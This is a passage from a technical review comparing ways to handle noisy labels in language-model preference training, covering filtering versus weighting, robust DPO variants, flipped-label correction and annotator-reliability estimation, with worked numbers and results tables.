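The explanation is an argument for averaging noisy labels rather than for continuous weights as such. If each reply's weight depends on its own label, the 50 lucky sarcastic replies get as much weight as the polite ones. An advantage computed from a single rating has the same flaw, and so does conditional training, which gives those replies the good tag. A filter could avoid the problem by using a classifier's estimate, which averages over similar replies, instead of the individual labels.

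Snell and colleagues' results on upvotes fit this. A filter based on real votes scored 7.06 out of 10, and one based on a model's predicted votes scored 7.86. But the model that predicted the votes also judged the output, so some of that gain would have appeared even if averaging had not helped.

### Weighting pairs by confidence

The newest direct comparison concerns preference pairs. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, train a small annotator model on the 30% of pairs that have human labels. It then labels the remaining pairs, and a larger model trains on those. Each pair's loss gets the weight

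weight = 2 × σ(reward gap) − 1

where the reward gap is the difference between the small model's rewards for the two responses. A gap of 0 gives a weight of 0, a gap of 1 gives 0.46 and a gap of 3 gives 0.91.

The paper compares its method, Confidence-Weighted Preference Optimization, with filters that keep only the most confident 30% or 40% of pairs. The table shows the percentage of cases in which a separate reward model preferred the trained model's answer to that of the same model before preference training.

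| Model and data | Top 30% | Top 40% | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B, harmlessness | 72.3 | 70.5 | 72.9 |
| OPT 1.3B, helpfulness | 70.1 | 66.3 | 72.7 |
| OPT 1.3B, both | 67.7 | 68.2 | 69.9 |
| Qwen 7B, harmlessness | 70.6 | 69.1 | 72.0 |
| Qwen 7B, helpfulness | 58.7 | 60.2 | 70.8 |
| Qwen 7B, both | 71.3 | 70.4 | 75.2 |
| Average | 68.5 | 67.5 | 72.3 |

Weighting scored best in every row, but half of its total lead over the better filter comes from the Qwen model on helpfulness, and each figure is from a single run. Every model trained for five passes through its data, so a filter that kept 30% of the pairs allowed only 30% as many updates, and the filtered models may simply have trained too little.

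The weighting formula mattered about as much as the choice between weighting and filtering. When Afzali and colleagues used σ(reward gap) itself as the weight on the Qwen model, so that no pair's weight fell below 0.5, the average dropped from 72.7% to 69.4%. This version did slightly worse than keeping the top 30% on harmlessness and on the combined data. A third formula, the raw gap capped at 1, averaged 68.4%.

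They also trained models with up to 14 billion parameters, but for these they compared weighting only with unweighted training. For a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with DPO, weighting raised the average over three datasets from 74.8% to 75.6%. The gain was larger with two other preference losses.

### Why the results conflict

Korbak and colleagues found advantage weighting nearly useless, while Baheti and colleagues found it close to the best method. One difference is that A-LoL, the method Baheti and colleagues used, gives a third of its data a weight of zero, whereas exponential weights never reach zero. In Korbak and colleagues' toxicity experiment, rewards ran from −1 to 0 and β was 1, so even a sentence scored as certainly toxic kept 37% of the weight of a harmless one. A model that learned the weighted data perfectly would still write such sentences about 37% as often as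 it would without weighting. Subtracting a baseline would not have helped, because good and bad continuations of the same text share a baseline. Conditional training cut average toxicity to 8% of its original level.

Weighting can help even when no weight reaches zero. Baheti and colleagues' reward weighting dropped no data and still beat imitation by 2.9 points. Zero weights also don't guarantee good results. Afzali and colleagues' raw-gap formula gives tied pairs a weight of zero, and it did worst of the formulas they tried.

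The choice of β explains more. For personal information, Korbak and colleagues used reward-weighted regression with β at 10 and a reward of minus the number of items found per character. A 50-character sentence with one email address therefore had a reward of −0.02 and a weight of 0.998, which made the training almost the same as unweighted imitation. The same was true of Hu and colleagues' weighting with β at 5. Korbak and colleagues chose β after comparing results, so steeper weights may have caused other problems.

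Steep weights can fail, as they did in Snell and colleagues' dialogue task. Grigsby and Qi tried nine versions of exponential weighting on three simulated robot tasks. The version that came first on one task came last on another, where it scored 26 points and the best version scored 3,622. Grigsby and Qi used a hard filter for the rest of their experiments.

The effect of weighting depends on the spread of the rewards as well as on β. Toxic sentences are rare in ordinary text. If 1% of sentences are clearly toxic and get a weight of 0.37, the effective sample size is still above 99% of the original, and the model trains on almost the same data as before. In Baheti and colleagues' data, many responses fell well below the expected reward for their prompt, so weighting could change the training data more.

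The difference between pretraining and fine-tuning cannot be the whole explanation, since Hu and colleagues' weights also failed in fine-tuning. The number of updates is a more likely cause of the lost capability. In the toxicity experiment, Korbak and colleagues trained the two weighted models with batches of 1,024 and the other models with batches of 64. They trained all the models on the same number of tokens, so the weighted ones received a sixteenth as many updates.

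The evidence suggests that the weights were too flat and, for toxicity, that there were too few updates. None of these studies confirmed this by repeating the toxicity experiment with a smaller β and the same batch size for every method.

Conditional training has outperformed filtering most consistently. It had the best overall results in Korbak and colleagues' study and the highest grade in Hu and colleagues'. In Snell and colleagues' dialogue task, a version that conditioned on the desired total reward scored −6.70, better than filtering but worse than the best version of advantage weighting. The model's output depends on the tag it is given when used. When Hu and colleagues conditioned their model on a reward of −5.0, it answered a question about time management with a garbled request for Python code.

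### A fair trial

A fair trial would start every method from the same model and give it the same examples and scores. Besides the filtered and weighted models, it should include one trained on all the data with equal weights, which Hu and colleagues lacked, and one trained on a random subset as large as the filtered one. To separate the effect of dropping examples from the effect of weighting them, it should also include a run that filters the data and then weights the remaining examples. Conditional training should be tested too, since it may beat all of these.

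The filter and the weights should be about equally selective, which researchers can arrange by matching their effective sample sizes. If the rewards are normal with a standard deviation of 1, a filter that keeps the top half has an effective sample size of 50%. Exponential weights reach the same figure when β is 1.2; Hu and colleagues used 5. At these matched settings, the two methods raise the average reward by nearly the same amount, 0.80 for the filter and 0.83 for the weights, so any remaining difference in results would come from how they spread the weight. Researchers should report the effective sample size even if they don't match it, and compare several levels of selectivity, because the best level may differ between methods.

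Every model should train for the same number of steps. However, a model trained on a filtered 30% of the data would need about 17 passes to match five passes through the full dataset, and it might start to memorise examples. Evaluating checkpoints saved during training would show whether the filtered model had peaked earlier.

Batches should also contain equal numbers of examples with non-zero weights. In one of Grigsby and Qi's robot tasks, expert actions made up less than 2% of the data. A filter scored 502 with randomly drawn batches and 828 with batches that favoured high-advantage examples. Having more examples with non-zero weights in each batch probably helped, though some of the gain may come from the extra emphasis on the highest advantages.

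Several seeds are necessary because the differences are small. Baheti and colleagues' average rewards typically varied by about half a point between seeds. With three runs per method, a difference of less than about one point could be chance, and all the differences between their main A-LoL variants are smaller than that. Researchers should also try as many cut-offs as values of β, and choose among them using questions that are not in the final test.

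The judge should be independent of the scorer that set the cut-off or the weights. Korbak and colleagues used the same scorers for both, so a model that learned to exploit a scorer's mistakes would have looked better aligned. Baheti and colleagues used a larger reward model as the judge, but it came from the same project as the reward model used in training. It is safer to use a judge that other people built from other data, and to have human raters check a sample of its decisions without knowing which method produced each answer.

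## Correcting or discarding wrong preference labels

A preference pair with two usable responses can still harm training if its label marks the wrong one as preferred. Unlike spam, such a pair can be repaired by swapping the label. A developer who suspects flipped labels can train on all the data unchanged, correct the loss for an assumed share of flips, drop suspicious pairs, reduce their weight, or reverse their labels. Dropping, reducing and reversing all require some idea of which labels are wrong, and a single label per pair provides little evidence of that.

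### Assuming one flip rate

If flips are random and rarer than correct labels, plain DPO still learns which response people prefer, but it underestimates how strongly. In the earlier example, a true gap of 2 shrank to about 1 when a fifth of the labels flipped. Two well-known corrections assume that every label has the same probability ε of being flipped:

conservative loss = (1 − ε) × loss(label as given) + ε × loss(label reversed)

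robust loss = [(1 − ε) × loss(label as given) − ε × loss(label reversed)] / (1 − 2ε)

Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in a 2023 note, trains a little on the opposite label. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) instead gives the opposite label a negative weight. Suppose 20% of the labels are flipped and the model favours the better response by a margin of 2. The ordinary DPO loss is 0.13 on a correct label and 2.13 on a flipped one, while the robust losses are −0.54 and 2.79. The robust loss therefore averages 0.8 × (−0.54) + 0.2 × 2.79 = 0.13, the same as the ordinary loss on a correct label. The two match at every margin, so with enough data, training on the noisy labels leads to the same model as training on clean ones.

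Conservative DPO does not have this property. In the example with a true gap of 2, it learns a gap of about 0.6, even smaller than plain DPO's. But it does stop the model from becoming overconfident about any single pair. This is because, with ε at 0.2, each pair's loss is lowest at a margin of 1.4 and rises beyond it.

Robust DPO instead adds ε/(1 − 2ε) to the gradient weight of every pair, or 0.33 when ε is 0.2, so the weight never falls to zero. This also strengthens the wrong updates from flipped pairs, so the method relies on correct pairs outnumbering them. For a simplified model, Chowdhury and colleagues show that, because of the extra noise, robust DPO needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as much data as DPO needs with clean labels, which is 2.8 times as much with 20% flips and 25 times with 40%.

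The researchers tested robust DPO by training GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews in a positive tone, using 10,000 pairs with 40% of the labels flipped. The average score from a sentiment classifier was 0.99 for robust DPO, 0.88 for plain DPO and 0.83 for conservative DPO. Plain DPO trained on clean labels also scored 0.99. The task was easy because the researchers had kept only pairs whose two reviews clearly differed in sentiment.

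There is an older way to use a single flip rate, which the statistician J. B. Copas proposed in 1988. It puts the flips inside the probability of the label:

loss = −log[(1 − ε) × σ(margin) + ε × σ(−margin)]

With ε at 0.2, a pair with a margin of −2 gets a gradient weight of 0.23, compared with 0.88 in plain DPO, because under the formula a label that strongly contradicts the model's preference is likely to be flipped. A single assumed flip rate can therefore produce a different weight for each pair.

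### What one label can reveal

Suppose a developer somehow knows the true gap in quality, d, between the two responses of a pair. An unflipped label can still point to the weaker response, because people choose it with probability 1/(1 + e^|d|) under the Bradley-Terry model. A flipped label can point to the better response for the same reason. If flipped and unflipped labels are equally likely, the best rule is to call a label flipped whenever it points to the weaker response, and this rule is wrong with

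probability of error = 1/(1 + e^|d|)

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that no other rule does better. Even so, the rule misclassifies 27% of labels when the gap d between the two responses is 1, and 5% when d is 3. Classifying every label in a large dataset correctly requires a gap of about the natural logarithm of the number of pairs. For 10,000 pairs that is 9.2, and at that gap only one person in 10,000 would choose the weaker response.

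Real flip rates are usually well below half, which makes it even riskier to call a label wrong. The table covers the case where 10% of labels are flipped and the developer removes every label that favors the weaker response.

| True gap | Error with equal odds | Removed labels that were flipped | Unflipped labels lost per flip removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 23% | 3.3 |
| 2 | 12% | 45% | 1.2 |
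| 3 | 5% | 69% | 0.4 |

This limit applies to both filters and weights, because both start from the same label and neither adds information to it, but they differ in the effect of a mistake. If a suspicious label has probability q of being flipped, training on it as given moves the model in the right direction with probability 1 − q and in the wrong direction with probability q, for an average push of 1 − 2q. Dropping the pair gives a push of zero, and reversing it gives 2q − 1. Reversing is therefore better than dropping only if more than half of the suspicious labels are flipped. Below half, the pair is still useful, though less so than a pair whose label is not in doubt, so reducing its weight works best.

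Zhu and colleagues, who weight individual tokens, derive an ideal weight that falls exponentially with the flip probability multiplied by the gradient's size, so a probable flip that would barely change the model can keep most of its weight.

Repeated labels overcome the limit by adding information. If the gap is 1 and 10% of labels flip, a single label favors the better response 68% of the time. The majority of three independent labels does so 76% of the time, and the majority of nine 88%. The developer can use the majority without knowing which labels were flipped. Repeated labels also let the developer estimate each annotator's reliability.

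### Lowering a weight until it reverses the label

Reliability-weighted DPO, the method that Luo and colleagues propose, covers everything from full acceptance to reversal with one number. Each pair has a reliability weight w between 0 and 1, which stands for the probability that the label reports the true preference and not its opposite:

P(label as given) = w × p + (1 − w) × (1 − p)

Here p is the model's probability for the labelled preference. When w is 1, the pair trains as in DPO. When w is 0.5, the formula gives 0.5 whatever the model predicts, so the pair has no influence. Below 0.5, the pair pushes the model in the opposite direction, and at 0 the label is fully reversed. An ordinary weight would simply multiply the loss.

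The method works in a loop:

1. Train with plain DPO, so that the margins start to carry some information.
2. Divide each pair's margin by a measure of how widely the margins spread.
3. Keep w at exactly 1 for pairs with positive or slightly negative margins, and lower it for pairs that the model contradicts more strongly.
4. Continue training with these weights, then recalculate them.

A penalty on −log w controls the third step. It penalizes small reductions enough that most pairs stay at 1, but it levels off, so a strong enough contradiction can outweigh the penalty even for a complete reversal. The developer sets how many standard deviations below zero a pair must be before w begins to fall. With this threshold at 0.85, a pair half a standard deviation below zero keeps its full weight. In the first update, a pair one standard deviation below zero gets 0.91 and a pair three below gets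 0.60. A separate setting determines whether later updates can reduce w to 0.

*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) splits each pair's training between the label as given, the reversed label and a "tie", which pulls the margin towards zero. The proportions depend on how far the pair's margin lies from the running average. With neutral settings, a pair two standard deviations below the average is treated as 96% reversed, 2% correctly labelled and 2% tied. A confidence factor then mixes this corrected loss with ordinary DPO, so pairs that don't clearly fit one of the three categories train almost as usual.

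Measuring margins from their average can make a pair look mislabeled even when the model ranks its responses the same way as the label. For example, if margins average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, a pair with a margin of 0.5 looks more likely to be flipped than correct. Luo and colleagues therefore measure from zero.

### How close hard trimming comes

Luo and colleagues compared these methods in simulations where they knew the true preference and which labels were flipped. They generated 2,000 or 8,000 comparisons, flipped 10% to 40% of the labels, and repeated each setting 100 times. Hard trimming, the filter here, drops a chosen share of the pairs that fit the model worst. The error is the distance between the estimated and true preference, relative to the size of the true one. The last two columns come from separate runs in which only the labels of clear-cut pairs, those with a gap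 of at least 3.5, could flip.

| Method | Error, random flips | Error, flips tied to an irrelevant feature | Clear-cut flips found | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.632 | 0.666 | – | – |
| Robust DPO | 0.406 | 0.556 | – | – |
| Copas's one-rate loss | 0.385 | 0.530 | – | – |
| Hard trimming | 0.410 | 0.560 | 94% | 95% |
| PLC-DPO | 0.394 | 0.536 | 99% | 35% |
| Reliability weights | 0.381 | 0.526 | 95% | 91% |
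| All labels correct | 0.162 | 0.167 | – | – |

Hard trimming performs very close to the reliability weights. On clear-cut flips, its flags are correct more often, and it estimates the direction of the preference about as well. PLC-DPO finds nearly every flip but also flags 15% of the correct labels, compared with 0.8% for the reliability weights and 0.4% for trimming.

Trimming does worse than reliability weighting when few labels are wrong. With no flipped labels, its error was 0.722, compared with 0.178 for the reliability weights and 0.162 for plain DPO. At 10% random flips, the errors were 0.304 for trimming and 0.227 for the weights, and at 40% they were almost equal. This is probably because, on clean data, most labels that contradict the model are real preferences between closely matched responses. If 88% of people prefer one response and a filter removes the other 12%, the preference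 looks unanimous and the model learns far too large a gap between the responses.

The comparison with the 1988 loss is even less favorable to the new method. The 1988 loss assumes only a single flip rate, yet its error under random flips is just 0.004 higher. Random flips also distorted the strength of the estimated preference much more than its direction. The average error in direction was 0.383 radians for plain DPO and between 0.374 and 0.391 for every other method. A developer who only wants to know which response is better therefore gains little from correcting random flips.

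Luo and colleagues tuned all the methods on a fifth of the comparisons with the correct labels restored, which a real project may not have. The tuned settings mostly reduced weights rather than reversing labels. When the researchers configured the method to reverse labels instead, it reversed 27% of the flipped labels if pairs with a gap of 1.5 could be flipped, and 85% if only pairs with a gap of 4.5 or more could be. In both cases, 98% to 99% of the reversals were correct. Reversal is therefore reasonable for obvious errors, such as a batch of files with the two columns swapped, but not for pairs with a small gap.

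### Flipped labels in a language model

For a more realistic test, Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs, with up to 30% of the labels flipped at random. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which a reward model scored each model's answer above that of plain DPO trained on the original labels, averaged over three seeds. Conservative and robust DPO were given the true flip rate.

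| Method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| Conservative DPO | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| Robust DPO | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| Reliability weights | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

Plain DPO's scores fall steadily, robust DPO recovers part of the loss, and conservative DPO does worse than plain DPO, as the arithmetic above suggests it would. The two methods that treat each pair separately stay above 50 throughout. Even with 30% of the labels wrong, they therefore produced models that gave better answers, by this measure, than a model trained with plain DPO on the original labels.

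It did so even though the method flagged only about 30% of the flipped labels, along with 11% to 13% of the unflipped ones. The flags were correct 24% of the time when 10% of labels were flipped, 40% when 20% were, and 50% when 30% were. That is better than choosing pairs at random, but at those rates reversing the flagged labels would have done harm or, at best, made no difference. The settings prevented reversal anyway, since no weight could fall below about 0.54. At a margin of −2, a pair with that weight has roughly 2% of its influence under plain DPO, so the pairs that the model contradicted most were nearly discarded and only the milder cases got a graded reduction.

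A method can miss 70% of the flips without performing worse, perhaps partly because it is not mainly correcting flips. PLC-DPO did equally well, yet when Luo and colleagues recalculated its corrections from the finished model, they found them spread evenly over flipped and unflipped pairs. But that model may have already learned some of the wrong labels. Cho, Ahn and Yun did find a difference in their runs with 20% flips, where the average share given to the reversed label was 0.47 for flipped pairs and 0.20 for the others. The winning methods also did not rank responses better. With 30% flips, the reliability-weighted model agreed with 61% of the correct labels on held-out pairs, compared with 65% for plain DPO and 67% for conservative DPO, which gave the worst answers.

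Cho, Ahn and Yun also used the same reward model to judge 8,000 unaltered UltraFeedback pairs, and it disagreed with 23% of the labels. The "clean" data may contain many errors, or the reward model may use different criteria from those behind the labels. Either would help explain why both methods beat plain DPO even with no added flips. Reducing the weights of randomly chosen pairs by the same amount would show how much of the gain comes from choosing the right pairs.

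The result also depends on how long training lasts. After one pass through the data, the reliability-weighted model's win rate fell from 48.8% with no labels flipped to 31.6% with 30% flipped. The margins became informative enough to keep the win rate steady only during the second pass, so a single pass is unlikely to give the protection shown in the table.

### Other methods and other tests

Papers on robust preference training rarely use the same test, and the ranking of methods changes with the setup. Dr. DPO, a method from 2024, weights each pair by an exponential of its loss, so pairs whose labels are unlikely under the model count less. In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on public dialogue data and flipped labels based on response length to simulate annotators who prefer short answers. When they flipped 20% or more of the labels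 this way, Dr. DPO ranked test pairs less accurately than plain DPO.

There is also a theoretical reason to be wary of Dr. DPO. Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025) prove in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* that a flipped pair's influence does not shrink to zero as the model becomes more certain that the label is wrong. The exponential weights are relative, so if all the flipped pairs are equally extreme, none loses weight.

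Cho, Kim and Kim's own method, GAPO, weights pairs without estimating whether their labels are wrong. For each batch, it shifts the model's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the average margin fastest, then gives less weight to the pairs whose margins drop furthest. It held up best under both random and length-dependent flips. On a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with 20% random flips, however, its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 27.8%, only slightly above Dr. DPO's 27.4%. Dr. DPO seems to be weak mainly when flips follow a pattern.

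ROPO, from 2025, can discard pairs but not reverse them, and it has the same problem with clean data that trimming had in the simulations. Cho, Ahn and Yun trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the Nectar dataset and compared each method with plain DPO on the same labels.

| Method | No added flips | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. DPO | 46.2 | 51.8 | 54.3 |
| ROPO | 25.9 | 56.5 | 69.3 |
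| PLC-DPO | 50.0 | 56.5 | 72.3 |

The rising figures do not show that flips improved anything, since the opponent, plain DPO, trained on the same flipped labels and got worse. The more important result is that ROPO did badly with no added flips, although it matched plain DPO in that setting on another dataset. A developer who doesn't know the flip rate takes a bigger risk with a method that discards pairs than with one that mostly leaves agreeing pairs alone.

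The best evidence for reversal comes from an experiment in which Cho, Ahn and Yun removed parts of PLC-DPO one at a time. The full method won an average of 59.0% of comparisons with plain DPO. A version that could only reduce the weight of uncertain pairs won 53.4%, and one that could ignore but not reverse them won 51.6%. The researchers reported only the four benchmarks on which the full method showed the clearest pattern, so these gaps may be exaggerated. One benchmark has 80 questions, and the method's score on it varied by about seven points between seeds. The reliability weights matched PLC-DPO in the later test with reversal ruled out, so reversal is probably less important than this experiment suggests.

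Starting the corrections too early is a more serious mistake. PLC-DPO's average fell to 48.9%, below plain DPO's, without the initial period of plain DPO or the confidence factor.

### When the model judges its own labels

All these pair-by-pair corrections can be criticized as circular. The model learns from the labels, its predictions determine which labels count as correct, and it then learns from those labels. Labels that express a minority view look like errors because the standard is whatever most of the data supports.

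Suppose 80 of 100 annotators prefer a detailed answer and 20 prefer a brief one. Plain DPO converges to a margin of 1.4, which corresponds to an 80% chance that a person prefers the detailed answer. No single label is enough to tell whether an annotator clicked the wrong button or likes short answers. A method that treats the 20 dissenting labels as flipped will discard or reverse them, which leaves the data unanimous. The margin then grows, and the dissenting labels look even more mistaken in the next round.

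Luo and colleagues concede that if label flips depend on some feature of the responses, even a minority of flipped labels can pull the first round of plain DPO towards the wrong preference, and their method will then stay near it. Their proof that the method recovers the true preference assumes that the first round already favours that preference. Experiments with random flips cannot expose this problem, because random flips don't systematically favour any kind of response and most labels in every region of the data are still correct.

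Cho, Ahn and Yun tested for self-confirmation in two ways. When they extended the initial period of plain DPO from 7% to 30% of training, PLC-DPO separated flipped from unflipped labels just as well, so its judgments do not simply preserve accidents of early training. On unaltered data, a separate reward model tended to disagree with the labels of the pairs that PLC-DPO marked most strongly for reversal. This is reassuring about careless errors but much less so about minority views, because a reward model trained on other people's majority preferences would reject the same labels. Cho, Ahn and Yun acknowledge that the method can fail when the model and its reference share systematic errors.

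PLC-DPO's tie option might have protected such pairs by leaving them undecided, but the share it gives to a tie barely changes when human annotators disagree. On a dataset with several judgments per pair, that share averaged 0.081 when annotators were unanimous and 0.090 when they were split.

Only evidence from outside the loop can settle which flagged labels are wrong, but the flags are a good guide to which pairs to check. In Luo and colleagues' test with 20% of labels flipped, the method flagged about 3,000 pairs, of which about 1,200 had been flipped. A random sample of 3,000 pairs would have included only about 600. If several new annotators review a flagged pair and nearly all contradict the original label, the developer can reverse it with some confidence. If they split, the original label was probably not an error and should be kept.

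## Limiting the influence of bad annotators

It is hard to tell from a single label whether it is wrong, but if a person has labelled 200 pairs, a developer can use those labels to estimate annotator reliability, the probability that the person's label is correct. The developer can then exclude the least reliable annotators or give their labels less weight.

### Estimating reliability

The most direct way to test annotators is to mix in questions whose answers the developer already knows. Ten such questions are too few. With a pass mark of seven, an annotator who guesses at random passes 17% of the time, and one who is right 80% of the time fails 12% of the time. With 50 questions and a pass mark of 35, those rates fall to 0.3% and 3%. Known-answer questions also tend to be clear-cut, so they overstate how accurate annotators are on close pairs.

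Asking an annotator the same question twice measures consistency rather than accuracy. If a person is right with probability p and errs independently each time, the two answers match with probability p² + (1 − p)². That is 68% for someone who is right either 80% or 20% of the time, and a person who always picks the longer answer scores 100%. Repeated questions can therefore reveal random clicking but not bias. Ghafouri and colleagues found that excluding inconsistent annotators reversed the majority judgment of harm on 18.6% of prompts.

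A third approach needs no known answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, worked on errors in patient records, where the true answer was often unavailable. Their method infers the answers and the error rates together:

1. Take the majority answer on each item as the provisional truth.
2. For each annotator, estimate how often they give each answer when the truth is A and when it is B.
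3. For each item, multiply the overall frequency of a possible true answer by the rates at which the annotators would have given their actual answers if it were true. Rescale the results so that they sum to one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, counting each item in proportion to these probabilities, until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal label the same 100 pairs. All three agree on 50, Cal dissents alone on 30, and Ana and Ben each dissent alone on 10. For simplicity, each person has a single accuracy and both answers are equally common. Ana and Ben each agree with the majority on 90% of pairs, and Cal on 70%. If those rates are used as their accuracies, Cal has a 3% chance of being right when he dissents alone, while Ana or Ben has a 30% chance. Re-estimating accuracy with these probabilities gives 89% for Ana and Ben and 65% for Cal. With further rounds, Ana and Ben stay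 at 89% and Cal settles at 63%.

However, accuracies of 11%, 11% and 37% would fit the same data equally well, because the fit depends only on the agreement rates. Starting from the majority vote selects the first solution, which is correct only if the majority is usually right.

The full method has separate error rates for each true answer, so it can overrule a majority. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives an example in which two of three annotators choose category 1, but the model gives that category a probability of only 0.11. The probability is low because category 1 makes up only 20% of items and the most accurate annotator chose the other category. If the categories were equally common, the probability would still be only 0.34.

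Dawid and Skene's model has no measure of how hard an item is. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, add one for comparisons by combining annotator reliability η with the Bradley-Terry model:

P(annotator prefers A to B) = η × σ(r(A) − r(B)) + (1 − η) × σ(r(B) − r(A))

Their method, Crowd-BT, alternates between estimating the quality of the responses and the reliability of the annotators. Luo and colleagues point out that it uses the same likelihood as reliability-weighted DPO, but with one weight per annotator instead of one per pair. As with the pair weights, an η of 0.5 gives an annotator's labels no effect, and an η of 0 reverses them.

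Crowd-BT also lowers an annotator's estimated reliability less for a mistake when the two responses are close in quality. When the gap in quality is 3, an annotator who clicks at random is 3.6 times as likely to prefer the worse response as one with a reliability of 0.9. When the gap is 0.2, the random annotator is only 1.1 times as likely to do so. The result still depends on the initial reliability estimates, so Chen and colleagues advise trusting everyone at first if most annotators are good, and starting from annotators' scores on questions with known answers if many are not.

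### Weighting votes by log-odds

Suppose several annotators vote on a pair whose responses, A and B, are equally likely beforehand to be the better one. A vote for A from someone with accuracy p has probability p if A is better and 1 − p if B is. It therefore multiplies the odds in favour of A by p/(1 − p), and a vote for B divides them by the same amount. If the annotators err independently, these factors multiply, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

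log-odds of A = Σ vote × log(p/(1 − p))

where a vote is +1 for A and −1 for B. Choosing A when the sum is positive minimises the chance of error. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit this rule to Nitzan and Paroush, who published it in 1982.

If three annotators have accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, their log-odds weights are 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41. A simple majority vote is right 79% of the time. The weighted vote is right 90% of the time, because the two weaker annotators together cannot outvote the strongest. Excluding everyone below 0.7 also gives 90%, since only the strongest annotator remains.

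The two methods choose the same labels here but assign them different confidence. Weighting gives a label a 95% chance of being correct if both weaker annotators support it and 80% if both oppose it, while exclusion gives 90% in both cases. A developer can use that difference to weight pairs in training.

Excluding annotators loses more when several fall just below the cut-off. If one annotator has an accuracy of 0.75 and four have 0.69, a cut-off at 0.7 leaves one vote, which is right 75% of the time. The weighted vote of all five is right 84% of the time.

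An annotator with an accuracy of 0.2 gets a weight of −1.39, so their vote for A counts as evidence for B. If two other annotators each have an accuracy of 0.7, a simple majority of the three is right 57% of the time. Excluding the bad annotator raises this to 70% (choosing at random when the other two disagree), and reversing the bad annotator's votes raises it to 83%. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) cautions that negative weights can cause problems in practice, even though they are mathematically optimal. For example, an annotator who misread the instructions may correct the mistake halfway through, and reversing their later votes would then spoil good labels.

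Log-odds weights are also unreliable when accuracy is estimated from a small sample. Someone who gets three out of three known answers right has an estimated accuracy of 1 and an infinite weight. Adding one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong one reduces the estimate to 0.8 and the weight to 1.39. Berend and Kontorovich also analyse the weight p − 1/2, which is always finite but gives experts relatively less influence. Five annotators with accuracy 0.6 can outvote one with accuracy 0.9 under this rule, but not under log-odds.

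Many preference datasets have only one label per pair, so there are no votes to combine. Training can instead weight each pair's loss by its annotator's reliability. As with suspicious labels, a label with accuracy p pushes the model in the right direction by 2p − 1 on average. Using that as the weight gives 0.8 to a label from an annotator with accuracy 0.9 and 0.2 to one from an annotator with accuracy 0.6.

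### Reliability weights in preference training

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, applied Dawid and Skene's method to DPO. Their main dataset has 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators, who could choose either response or a tie. The method, RGPO, estimates the true label of each comparison and drops those it considers most likely to be ties. It then weights the rest by how strongly the reliable annotators agree:

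consistency = 1 − entropy of the reliability-weighted vote

weight = ½ × [tanh(consistency/λ) + 1]

Consistency ranges from 0 for an even split to 1 for a unanimous vote. With λ at 1, the weights range only from 0.50 to 0.88. A three-to-two split among equally reliable annotators has a weight of 0.51, so it still counts more than half as much as a unanimous vote. The table gives percentage win rates for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

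| Training method | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on equal-vote labels | 35.6 | 43.7 |
| Same, without the least confident judgments | 36.1 | 45.2 |
| Consistency weights, no reliability estimates | 35.8 | 42.5 |
| Reliability-based labels, no weights | 37.5 | 45.4 |
| Full RGPO | 38.3 | 46.6 |

Most of the gain comes from the new labels, but some may come from filtering, because RGPO dropped 29% of the comparisons as ties, compared with 12% under equal voting. The confidence filter in the second row uses annotators' self-reported confidence, so it does not test the effect of excluding unreliable annotators.

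The gains also don't depend on knowing who the annotators were. In a second dataset without identities, Huang and colleagues treated all judgments in the same position in each record as coming from one person. RGPO still raised the adjusted win rate from 28.8% to 31.8%. They found that scoring differed between positions and argue that these differences carry real information. Much of RGPO's benefit may instead come from how it handles disputed pairs, regardless of who judged them.

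The reliability estimates were least trustworthy for the annotators with the lowest scores, whom a developer would most want to exclude. In the main dataset, the average score was 0.65, and scores below 0.4 belonged mainly to annotators who had labelled very few items, so a cut-off at 0.4 would mostly have removed newcomers.

### Four kinds of bad annotator

How well exclusion and weighting work depends on how the person goes wrong.

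| Annotator | Exclusion below a cut-off | Log-odds weights |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks at random | Removes the labels | Weight near zero |
| Usually wrong | Removes the labels and the information in them | Negative weight recovers the information |
| Accurate except on one topic | Keeps every label | High weight, even on that topic |
| Member of a coordinated group | Keeps every label if the group passes the test | High weight, possibly above that of honest annotators |

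Filtering and log-odds weighting differ in how they treat a random clicker's lucky score. A clicker who correctly answers seven out of ten questions with known answers passes a cut-off of 0.7 and gets a full vote. Log-odds weighting gives that clicker a weight of 0.85, compared with 2.20 for someone who gets nine right.

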